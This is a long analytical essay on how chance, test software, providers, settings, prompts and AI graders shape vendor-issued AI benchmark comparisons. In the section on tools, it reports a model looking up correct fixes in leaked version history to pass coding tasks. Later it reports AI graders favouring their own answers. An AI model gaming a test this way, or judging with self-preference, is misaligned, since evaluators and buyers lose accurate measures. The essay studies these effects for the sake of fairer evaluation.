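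The standard error of an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. Cruz and Rey-Blanco estimate a standard error of 2.3 points for MDIA on the full benchmark of 525 tasks, which corresponds to 4.7 points on 128 tasks and about 7 on 50. In their tests, a new reasoning model appeared to raise MDIA's score by 3.1 points after 128 tasks but lowered it by 1.65 points on all 525.

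Readers can calculate a maximum for the standard error even if the issuer publishes only an average and the number of items. If every item scores between 0 and 100, the standard deviation, s, cannot exceed 50, so the standard error for 525 items cannot exceed 50/√525, or about 2.2. The estimate for MDIA is slightly above this maximum, so either some answers score below zero, which the negative points in the rubrics would allow, or the estimate is a little too high. The examples below use 2.3 for every system in OpenAI's table. This is an assumption for ChatGPT for Clinicians, because OpenAI has not published its standard error.

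The formula s/√n also assumes that the items are independent, and in many benchmarks they aren't. Humanity's First Exam has families of four close variants, and a model that gets one variant wrong will probably get the others wrong too, so 400 such questions provide less information than 400 unrelated ones. If a model always got all four variants right or all four wrong, the true standard error would be twice s/√n. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which adds a term for the correlation within each group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

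Small samples also make the usual 95% intervals unreliable. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks with known true scores. With 100 items, the intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The problem can be worse with only a few items. MDIA 1.0.50 scored 100 on all eight of the benchmark's rheumatology tasks when Gemini graded them. Because the scores are identical, s is zero and the formula gives an interval from 100 to 100, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from about 68% to 100% here if each task is treated as passed or failed.

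Part of the chance error comes from the choice of questions, and the rest comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently each time. Asking every question several times reduces only the model's part. In Miller's hypothetical benchmark with right-or-wrong answers and evenly spread difficulty, two runs per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. The operator has to average the repeated scores for each question before applying the formula. Treating Artificial Analysis's four runs of HealthBench Professional as 2,100 separate items would make the standard error too small, at half of s/√525. Miller advises against making answers less random by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how varied they are, because this changes the behaviour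 under test and can even increase the standard error.

Whether to allow for chance in which questions were chosen depends on the claim. A claim about which system did better on these exact 525 tasks only has to allow for variation in the systems' answers. A hospital choosing software cares about questions that aren't on the test, so it has to allow for both sources of chance. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first target benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An interval is therefore hard to interpret unless the issuer says which of the two it describes.

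### Two systems on the same items

If two systems answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between their averages would be √(SE₁² + SE₂²). With 2.3 points for each, that comes to 3.3. But systems on the same benchmark share their luck with the questions. An unusually hard batch lowers both scores and leaves the difference more or less alone. The formula for shared items is

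√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ·SE₁·SE₂)

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two systems' item scores. It is 1 if their scores rise and fall together perfectly from item to item, and 0 if there is no such relation. A paired comparison gets the same result more directly. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains, subtracting one system's score from the other's on every item removes much of the difficulty they share, and the analyst then applies s/√n to the differences.

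The averages contain no information about ρ. Suppose A answers 300 of 500 questions correctly (60%) and B answers 280 (56%). Both rows of this table fit those totals:

| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | ρ | Standard error of the 4-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar systems | 270 | 30 | 10 | 190 | 0.84 | 1.3 |
| Dissimilar systems | 170 | 130 | 110 | 90 | 0.02 | 3.1 |

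Suppose system A scores 60% and system B scores 56% in each of two comparisons. In the first, the systems are similar and disagree on only 40 questions. A wins 30 of them, which would be very unlikely if the two were equally good. In the second, the systems are dissimilar and disagree on 240 questions. A wins 130 to 110, which could easily be luck. Someone who sees only the average scores can't tell these two cases apart.

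*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of the difference is usually about the same as that of a single score, which by the formula implies a ρ of about 0.5. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) tested six small open models on 1,497 exam questions, and the standard errors there imply a ρ a little under 0.4. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, so 0.5 is only a rough guess for medical answers that earn partial credit under a rubric.

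Pairing helps some comparisons much more than others. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) compared 58 models, which make 1,653 pairs. A paired test found significant differences in 54 of those pairs, while an unpaired test of the same scores found none. In Mandujano Reyes's data, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly whether or not the test was paired. Pairing works best with repeated runs. Wang gives the example of models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. With a single run, an unpaired comparison detects only gaps of 11 points or more. Pairing lowers the smallest detectable gap to 8 points, and pairing with many runs per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

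### Is MDIA ahead?

MDIA's lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians is 3.7 points. Dividing it by the standard error of the difference gives a number called z. If the two systems were equally good, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time, and researchers conventionally call a result beyond that range statistically significant. With a standard error of 2.3 for both scores, the outcome depends on ρ:

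| ρ | Standard error of the difference | z | 95% interval for MDIA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 1.1 | −2.7 to 10.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.6 | −0.8 to 8.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 0.9 to 6.6 |

The lead becomes statistically significant when ρ, the correlation between the two systems' item scores, rises above about 0.66. It is not significant at Wang's typical value of 0.5, but 0.66 is plausible for two systems answering the same clinical questions under the same rubrics. With the item scores for ChatGPT for Clinicians, a few lines of code would show whether the lead is significant.

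Cruz and Rey-Blanco write that the lead "lies within bootstrap σ", meaning their standard error of 2.3 points. This is wrong, because the lead is 3.7 points, which also exceeds 3.3, the standard error of the difference if ρ is zero. The lead is, however, smaller than 1.96 standard errors of the difference unless ρ exceeds about 0.66. Their conclusion that the lead is suggestive but not decisive is still reasonable. They also blame the lack of a significance test on OpenAI's failure to publish confidence intervals. An interval would have supplied the product's standard error but not ρ, so it would have allowed only the weak unpaired test in the top row of the table.

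The gap between GPT-5.4 (48.1) and Claude Opus 4.7 (47.0) is a much clearer case. For practical purposes, the two models tied. A difference of 1.1 points would need a ρ of about 0.97 to be significant, which is probably out of reach. In Miller's hypothetical benchmark with right-or-wrong answers, two runs of the same model correlate at only 0.33, because the model answers differently each time. Rubric scores are likely to be steadier, but 0.97 would be high even for one model tested twice. At a ρ of 0.5, by Miller's sample-size formula, a benchmark would need about 18,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 1.1-point difference, which is more than the 15,079 conversations in OpenAI's whole pool.

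Some gaps are so large that luck is a poor explanation for them, even if readers don't know the correlation ρ. ChatGPT for Clinicians beat plain GPT-5.4 by 10.9 points, which gives a z of 3.4 if ρ is zero and a larger z if ρ is positive. Readers can work this out from the published averages and a rough guess at the standard error.

They should allow for the number of comparisons, though. OpenAI's table has seven AI systems, which make 21 pairs, and testing more pairs makes it likelier that one will look significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 questions and found at least one false winner in 19% of the trials, above the intended 5%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of pairs. For 21 pairs, this raises the threshold for z from 1.96 to about 3.0, which the product's lead over GPT-5.4 still exceeds. In Mandujano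 Reyes's own comparison of six models, only three of the five significant pairs remained significant after the correction, and one of those three failed under another defensible method.

### Errors that intervals leave out

All of these calculations concern chance. They assume that the operator ran and graded both systems properly, and they cannot detect whether that assumption is false.

In TietAI's own tests, for example, MDIA gained 7.9 points once the test software stopped dropping the earlier messages of each conversation. That gain has a z of 2.4 even with ρ at zero, so anyone running a significance test would correctly conclude that it was more than luck, but they would be wrong to take it as a sign of better medical reasoning. If OpenAI had tested Claude with similarly faulty software, the confidence interval around Claude's score would have looked normal.

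A larger benchmark makes this problem worse because it narrows the confidence interval without correcting the grader's bias. Suppose a grader marks one company's answers 3 points too low. On 525 tasks, the interval extends about 4.5 points either side of the score, so it would usually still include the correct score. On 20,000 tasks, it extends only 0.7 points and would almost never include the correct score.

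*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows the same pattern in simulations, where ordinary confidence intervals miss the true value more often as the number of items grows. The paper proposes scoring a sample of answers with several graders and several wordings of the prompt, and adding the resulting variation to the standard error. In its applications to safety ratings and political ideology, the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. The correction is a clear improvement, but it only covers choices that someone thought to vary. It would not account for a harness that cuts off long answers without the operator's knowledge.

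Many systematic errors do not affect a comparison. A strict grader that takes 3 points off every system leaves the gaps between them unchanged. An error threatens neutrality when it affects some systems and not others, and such an error can be too small to notice in the average scores. For example, the blank answers in MDIA's worst run probably lowered its score by no more than about one standard error.

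### Equal averages, opposite advice

An average can also hide which kinds of question a system gets right. Suppose a hospital compares two models on ten questions, six about adults and four about children. Model A gets seven right and model B gets six. The table shows two invented sets of results that both fit those totals, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Question | Patient | A, set 1 | B, set 1 | A, set 2 | B, set 2 |
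|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | adult | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | adult | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | adult | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | adult | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | adult | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | adult | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | child | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | child | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | child | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | child | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

In set 1, model A answers all four questions about children correctly and model B answers only one, so a children's ward should choose A. In set 2, the results for children are reversed, so the ward should choose B. The issuer would publish the same average scores, 70% and 60%, in both cases.

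Something similar seems to have happened with MDIA, although the evidence is weaker than it looks. With Gemini as the grader, the formatting rule that lowered MDIA's overall score by about 2.5 points raised its score by 22 points in surgery and lowered it by 22 in rheumatology. Cruz and Rey-Blanco attribute this to the rule's template, which they say suited procedural specialties but not those that depend more on reasoning.

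That may be right, but surgery has only 17 tasks and rheumatology eight. If ρ between the two versions was about 0.5, the surgery change has a standard error of about 12 points, and the change is just under twice that. The benchmark covers more than 20 specialties, so chance alone should produce about one change of that size. The rheumatology score is especially unstable, with three versions of MDIA scoring 67, 45 and 100 on the same eight tasks. Item scores let readers examine subgroups, but they also make it easy to find patterns that aren't there, so each subgroup needs its own interval and an allowance for multiple comparisons.

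### What each level of data makes possible

| Check | Averages with intervals | Item scores | Full answers with grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test whether a large gap is luck | yes | yes | yes |
| Paired comparison | no | yes | yes |
| Subgroup analysis | no | yes, if items have labels | yes |
| Finding empty or cut-off answers | no | hints only | yes |
| Regrading | no | no | yes |

Intervals are easy to publish and prevent the worst overreading of small gaps. An issuer can also publish ρ for each pair of systems without releasing any items, as both Miller and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommend. For OpenAI's seven AI systems, that would be 21 extra numbers. Readers could then run the paired test, although they would have to trust the issuer's arithmetic.

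With item scores, outsiders can do the arithmetic themselves and answer questions that the issuer never asked. Wang could estimate the noise in many benchmarks without running them because their maintainers had released results for each question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models from many different tests on one scale, had to rely on averages because many item results were unavailable. As a result, splitting a benchmark in two would double its influence on the scale without changing any result. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models and uses it to find low-quality questions and to check whether a benchmark's items measure one ability or several.

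Item scores are a poor guide to what went wrong. A zero may mean bad advice, a refusal, a blank answer or a lost connection. A full score can also mislead. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined τ-bench, which tests AI agents on customer-service jobs. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counts the task as a success if the agent leaves the booking database unchanged. A program that returned nothing therefore scored 38%, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Anyone checking the item scores for suspicious zeros would have missed these blank answers because they earned full marks, but anyone reading the answers would have noticed them easily.

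With the full answers, outsiders can also replace the grader, recalculate the scores without the length adjustment, check whether one company's answers tend to stop mid-sentence at the token limit, and find grading mistakes. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which evaluators found errors by reading run records, including a scoring bug that understated the performance of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on one benchmark.

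For systems that use tools, even the final answers may not be enough to reveal a fault. If a search tool stopped working halfway through a run, the later answers might just look less well informed. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) concludes that checking whether the tools stayed available almost always requires the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the agent received and did. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports a different fault, which an analysis of the logs revealed after scoring was finished. The instructions for an agent from τ-bench's official code contained actual examples from the benchmark, so the paper excludes that agent from its analysis.

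## Experiments on prompts, settings and test software

Confidence intervals don't account for how someone ran a test. Researchers can measure how this affects scores by changing one thing about the run while keeping the model and questions fixed. They have found score shifts ranging from a few points, which may be due to chance, to more than 40. As with grading errors, the average size of a shift matters less for neutrality than whether the shift differs between models.

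### Prompts, scaffolds and computing resources

Epoch AI examined the steps of running a benchmark to find where two evaluators might do things differently. Its main example was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Four widely used test programs word the prompt differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open-weights model from OpenAI, with several prompts and temperatures and got average scores between 74% and 80%. Repeating the test with nothing changed gave about the same spread. The wording of the prompt seems to matter little for a modern reasoning model answering simple questions.

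Agents' scores are much more sensitive to the test setup. An agent works through a scaffold (also called a harness), software that gives the model tools, returns the results and decides when to stop. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software bugs, Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that, among models on the public SWE-bench leaderboard with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. Repeat submissions of the same model with the same scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points, though there were only five such cases.

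Small experiments can make scaffolds look more important than they are. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tried four scaffolds with three models on 15 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, one attempt each. GPT-4o's score varied by 27 points across scaffolds, but that is a difference of only four tasks, and chance variation in a single trial was about 13 points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) argues that most claims about scaffolds are made without comparing the effect to that of a plain rerun. Its own tests still found real effects in particular pairings of model and scaffold, and a scaffold that helped one model could hurt another.

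The computing resources given to an agent also affect its score. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the setup with the most resources scored 6 points higher than the one with the least on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and the difference was statistically significant. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench later used Anthropic's method to set time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with generous limits, then looked for limits that did not affect the scores.

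### One model, several providers

Anyone can host an open-weights model, so evaluators often buy access from a hosting provider instead of the developer. Epoch AI tested several such models on GPQA Diamond, changing only the provider and averaging four runs for each. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with the best of 15 providers and under 40% with the worst two, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

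Scores differed between providers because some rejected requests due to rate limits, returned empty answers or cut answers off below the token limit they advertised. In one case, a setting got lost between an intermediary and the host, so gpt-oss scored the same at all three levels of reasoning effort. Epoch AI retried each failed question up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed, because it wanted to show how providers differ. For its own leaderboard, it normally resolves all errors before publishing, and an evaluator who did the same would see a smaller spread. But Epoch AI found that providers handle new models worse than established ones, and vendors publish most of their comparisons when a model is new.

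The programming interface can also affect scores. Epoch AI cites a claim by MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, that its model scored 23 points higher on τ-bench through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one that many evaluators use for every model. OpenAI claims a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its own newer interface. Both companies have a reason to steer evaluators towards the interfaces they prefer. But if MiniMax's figure is roughly right, evaluators who test every model through the standard interface put MiniMax's model at a large disadvantage, even though they treat all models alike.

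The most detailed work on this problem is *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026), a protocol also called IBIB, short for Iterate Business Intelligence Benchmark. Stenstrom and colleagues ran eleven systems once each on 128 office tasks with documents, spreadsheets, charts, tools and databases. They count the provider, numerical precision, effort setting and test software as part of the system they score. Before a test, the protocol checks whether the provider can carry out the kinds of request the tasks require.

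They learned the need for this check from the model Qwen3.6-27B, which they ran through three providers with the same weights:

| Provider | Score | What the later check found |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | 26.12 | accepted 4 images per request; the test needs up to 13 |
| CoreWeave | 62.25 | stopped at 32,768 tokens despite advertising 262,144 |
| Name withheld | 68.27 | passed |

Stenstrom and colleagues withhold the third provider's name because its terms forbid benchmarking. With one run each, the 6-point gap between the last two providers could be chance, but the 42-point gap between the first and the third is hard to attribute to chance. A second model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 77.38 on one endpoint and 82.54 on another, a difference with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 10.60. The test software and the code that reads the model's tool requests also changed between those two runs, so the difference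 may not come from the provider.

Scoring code affected the results too. GLM-5.2, combined with a sister model for images, came last with 41.10, partly because the scoring code accepted only bare JSON, a structured data format, and rejected 23 answers that had ordinary text around valid JSON. Less strict code would have accepted most of these answers for grading. Leaving failed responses out of the average also changes the ranking, moving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna from fifth place to first.

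Stenstrom and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest at length. All three work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, and several of the systems they ranked come from competitors. They left Iterate's own products out of the ranking, but they do not think this removes the conflict, because the company originally built the tasks to test its own systems. The tasks are also secret, so outsiders cannot check whether they favour anyone. The conclusion that buyers should judge complete systems rather than models may also suit Iterate, since it sells complete systems. However, the image and token limits are easy to verify independently, and they support the paper's main point even if readers do not trust its ranking.

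### Tools and extra attempts

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks at different levels of reasoning effort. One benchmark used 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test. The test's original environment includes each project's version history, which can contain the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the fix in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra high.

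When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, all eight models scored 11 to 30 points lower at their highest tested effort, and the drop was statistically significant for five. Luna led Sol 84% to 77% in the original environment, but Sol led 59% to 57% in the corrected one. With 44 tasks, either lead is weak evidence of which model is better. The uneven losses matter more, because a leak of this kind can favour whichever model is better at exploiting it.

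Allowing a second attempt also raises scores. Sun and colleagues let each model try a task at its lowest effort and retry at its highest if an external check rejected the result. Compared with a single attempt at the highest effort, this raised Sol's score on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and Kimi K3's from 73.0% to 84.3%. An operator who retried only one model's failures could therefore create a lead of several points.

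### Tuning for the model one knows

Results with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, suggest how much a vendor's knowledge of its own model can raise that model's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. Rivals might have gained as much from their own vendors' products. A table that compared Claude using Claude Code with rivals using the standard scaffold would therefore add 9.5 points to Claude's score without giving the rivals the same opportunity.

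Prompt tuning can have the same effect. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) used six automatic methods to tune prompts for eight models, and tested the tuned prompts three times on 559 chess puzzles. Tuning raised the score of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite from 26.3% to 33.9%, enough to overtake two models that had started more than 5 points ahead. Lesort and colleagues then gave the best prompt for each of seven models to the other models. Scores rose in 31 of the 49 pairings and fell in 16. The prompt tuned for Flash Lite had produced the largest gain on the model it was tuned for, but it lowered the scores of five of the seven other models.

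Other experiments also found that tuning transfers poorly. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) tested four prompts that had significantly improved the results of Google's Gemma 3 12B on its weakest group of examples. None of the gains held up on GPT-4o mini or Qwen3-235B. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), AI models rewrote agent scaffolds to suit a particular target model. On three of the benchmark's tasks, every scaffold kept only part of its gain when it ran a different model. In the chess study, however, the prompt written for a small model called Jev helped all seven others. An issuer that tunes a prompt on its own model and uses it for every model may therefore help its rivals, but it will probably help itself more.

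Prompt selection alone can change a model's ranking. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search and sorting, with about 40 reasonable prompts on each of 11 datasets. When the fifth-place model used its best prompts and the others kept their defaults, it rose to third. Any of the six could come first when it used its best prompts and the others used their worst.

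The last scenario is an upper limit, and nobody would choose the worst prompts for rivals by accident. It is still relevant to vendor-issued benchmarks because, as Kostiuk and Enevoldsen point out, it requires one party to control every model's prompt. A vendor running its own benchmark can do that, while a contributor to a public leaderboard controls only the prompt for its own model. The six models tested were very small, so larger ones may be less sensitive to the choice of prompt.

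### Identical settings that favour one model

Giving every model the same prompt can still favor one of them. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, ran six models on seven benchmarks of 308 to 1,000 questions each, using five kinds of prompt. On MedCalc-Bench, where the model calculates a value from a patient's notes, OpenAI's o3 Mini scored 34.0% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21.0% with the standard prompt, which did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. With a prompt that did, o3 Mini scored 34.2% and Claude 35.3%.

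Both models got the same kind of prompt each time. But o3 Mini reasons before answering even when not asked to, while Claude, in the mode tested, did not, so with the plain prompt only o3 Mini had the benefit of reasoning first. When Aali and colleagues gave each model its best prompt, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Asking for reasoning raised the average score from 61.4% to 66.2%, and more elaborate tuning brought it only to 66.3%.

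Reasoning effort is now a setting that users choose directly, and it can have a much larger effect. Sun and colleagues tested the models on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, ten times per problem. They also ran each model once on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. These are the scores, in percent, for two of the models:

| Effort | Claude Sonnet 5, AIME | GPT-5.6 Sol, AIME | Claude Sonnet 5, Terminal-Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench |
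|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 79.7 | 55.3 | 75.3 | 66.3 |
| low | 72.3 | 96.7 | 57.3 | 76.4 |
| medium | 86.3 | 97.7 | 64.0 | 76.4 |
| high | 96.7 | 99.7 | 70.8 | 85.4 |
| extra high | 97.3 | 99.7 | 75.3 | 82.0 |

Claude leads on AIME by 24 points with reasoning switched off and trails by 24 at low effort. In either case, an issuer could honestly report that it ran both models at the same setting. Each vendor also defines "low" for its own models, and nothing ensures that Anthropic's and OpenAI's use the same amount of computation at that setting.

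Leaving the effort setting unspecified does not solve the problem, because defaults differ between vendors. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models default to medium effort, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 default to high. To check Sonnet 5's default, Moon ran each of 30 AIME problems five times with effort set to "high" and five times with it unspecified. Accuracy was 92.7% and 91.3%, respectively, a difference well within chance.

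In Sun and colleagues' AIME results, Sonnet 5 would lead GPT-5.6 Luna by about 11 points at these defaults (96.7% against 85.3%). With both models set to high, the gap is 2 points.

Scaffolds can also suit some models better than others. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models with seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. Kimi K3 scored about 7 points lower with Claude Code than predicted from Kimi K3's average across scaffolds and Claude Code's average across models. An evaluator who used Claude Code for every model would therefore have put Kimi K3 at a disadvantage, despite treating all the models the same way.

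These reversals don't always happen, and large gaps between models usually remain. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, tried three prompts on 15 models and found that the prompt's typical effect was about 14% of the gap between the best and worst models. Models in the middle of the ranking often changed places, but the top and bottom groups stayed apart. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) finds that a new scaffold roughly preserves the order of the models, and argues that good engineering rarely lifts a weak model past a much stronger one.

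For agents, how well different scaffolds agree on the ranking of models depends a lot on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports agreement of 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, where 1 means full agreement. The lower figure is very uncertain, with a range from almost 0 to 0.58.

### Same settings for all, or the best for each

Using identical settings for every model is cheaper and easier to check than finding the best settings for each, and it gives testers fewer chances to favour a model once the test has started. Epoch AI warns that adapting the scaffold to each model risks tuning the scaffold to the test and makes direct comparisons difficult. It considers a standard scaffold usually enough to compare models, and recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do.

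However, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimization before Evaluation* that companies adapt prompts to the model they buy rather than use a standard one, so a test should do the same. They tuned prompts separately for five models from 2024, on three public datasets and five from the software company SAP. On average, the rankings before and after tuning agreed only weakly, with about six of every ten pairs of models in the same order. This evidence is limited because they tuned each prompt only once and did not measure how much the results would vary, and some of the models may have been nearly tied to begin with. They also could not name the models, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

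"Best settings for each" has a serious weakness when a vendor issues the benchmark, because the vendor will probably search harder, or at least more skilfully, for its own model's settings. Automatic tuning with an equal budget reduces this problem, but a model used to help write prompts may produce prompts that suit related models better. Lesort and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help write many of their prompts, and another Gemini model gained the most. The helper probably did not cause this, since a method that did not use it produced nearly the same gain. Letting each vendor submit its own settings before the test would be fairer, provided all vendors have equal access to practice questions.

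Evaluators cannot always test every model with the same settings. In its notes on Terminal-Bench, Epoch AI says that some agent products set or adjust the reasoning effort themselves, and evaluators cannot override them. Sun and colleagues could not run GLM-5.2 at low effort because it offers only none, high and max. They also gave four models three to nine times the usual time limit on Terminal-Bench because of the hosting service's performance. An equal limit would have penalised those models for slow hosting.

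The better rule depends on the claim. Someone who wants to know which model handles an ordinary request best should use identical settings, while someone choosing a product to build on should want each model at its best. Vendors that issue benchmarks would be sensible to report both. If the vendor's model leads under common settings and under the settings its rivals recommend for their own models, the choice of settings probably doesn't explain the lead. If it leads under only one, buyers should ask which is closer to their own use.

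### What a vendor did with the freedom

In OpenAI's HealthBench Professional table, GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.7 by 1.1 points. Many of the shifts in these experiments are several times larger, so different settings could plausibly have reversed that order, or just as well have widened the gap. The experiments show how much an operator can change scores, but the researchers chose the conditions themselves and did not observe how any vendor had run its own comparison.

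Kostiuk and Enevoldsen come closest to providing evidence of how developers actually behave. For most of their models, the published scores were higher than the median score across the prompts they tried, as one would expect if developers reported results from the prompt that gave the highest score. They stress that this need not be deliberate, since a developer may just report the prompt that worked best during development. Developers may also have trained their models with the published prompt, which would make it work unusually well without any selection.

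Visible differences in treatment can be equally ambiguous. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's public test code gives two older Claude models a long system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the question) and gives reasoning models none. OpenAI may have wanted to test Claude under realistic conditions, but the prompt may also have lowered Claude's scores. Running Claude with and without it would show whether the prompt helped or hurt. To show that OpenAI exploited the choice, someone would also need to know which alternatives it tried first and how they scored.

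## Experiments on AI graders and question selection

A vendor's comparison could favour one company even if nobody disputed the settings used for each model, because the scores also depend on which AI grader marks the answers and which questions are in the test. OpenAI chose both the grader and the questions for HealthBench Professional.

### Measuring self-preference

If a grader compares its own answers with another model's and picks its own 70 times out of 100, its verdicts are fair if its answers were better 70 times, but show self-preference if they were better only 50 times. To tell these cases apart, a study needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the grader. Researchers have used human labels, tasks with an answer key, and pairs of answers that other judges rated as equally good.

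The best-known early demonstration that AI graders favour their own output is *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024). Using summaries of news articles, they found that models better at recognising their own text tended to prefer it more strongly.

Answer keys seem to offer a cleaner test of self-preference, but they may not separate it from poor grading. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) counts how often a grader picks its own answer when that answer is worse than the other model's. In one set of results, 11 open-weights graders did so in 40% to 68% of such cases. A grader choosing at random would do so in 50%. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell a right solution from a wrong one, whoever wrote it.

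Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They kept the question and the better answer, but replaced the grader's own inferior answer with an inferior answer from a different model. Only the extra support that the grader gives its own answer counts as self-preference. They applied this to four earlier studies, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues. These are some of the results:

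| Grader | Task | Average probability of picking its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | exam questions (MMLU) | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | exam questions (MMLU) | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | exam questions (MMLU) | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-4 | news summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | news summaries (CNN) | 46.8% | −22.2 points |

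Across all the tests, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. The drop is less dramatic than it sounds because the original figures include all the votes that an undecided grader would have cast for its own answer anyway. Some of the remaining effects are large, especially for bigger models. The effect in the news summaries disappeared, and both OpenAI models gave more support to other models' inferior summaries than to their own. Those tests had only 59 to 173 examples each, and GPT-5 supplied the quality labels, so they weaken the 2024 finding but are not conclusive. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that self-preference exists but that earlier studies often attributed it to the wrong models.

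### Twenty models and equally good answers

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of matched quality instead. They had 20 models respond to 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then chose twice between its own answer and an equal one, with the order swapped the second time. A preference for its own answer counted only if the model chose that answer both times. The baseline was how often the same model picked a designated answer when neither answer was its own.

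LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer 74% of the time, compared with a baseline of 43%, a self-preference of 31 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a self-preference of 23 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer only 19% of the time, 23 points below its baseline. Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear preference. Seven of the 20 were poor graders, which picked the better answer less than 80% of the time even when the difference was obvious. Of the other 13, six favoured their own answers, five favoured others' and two were neutral.

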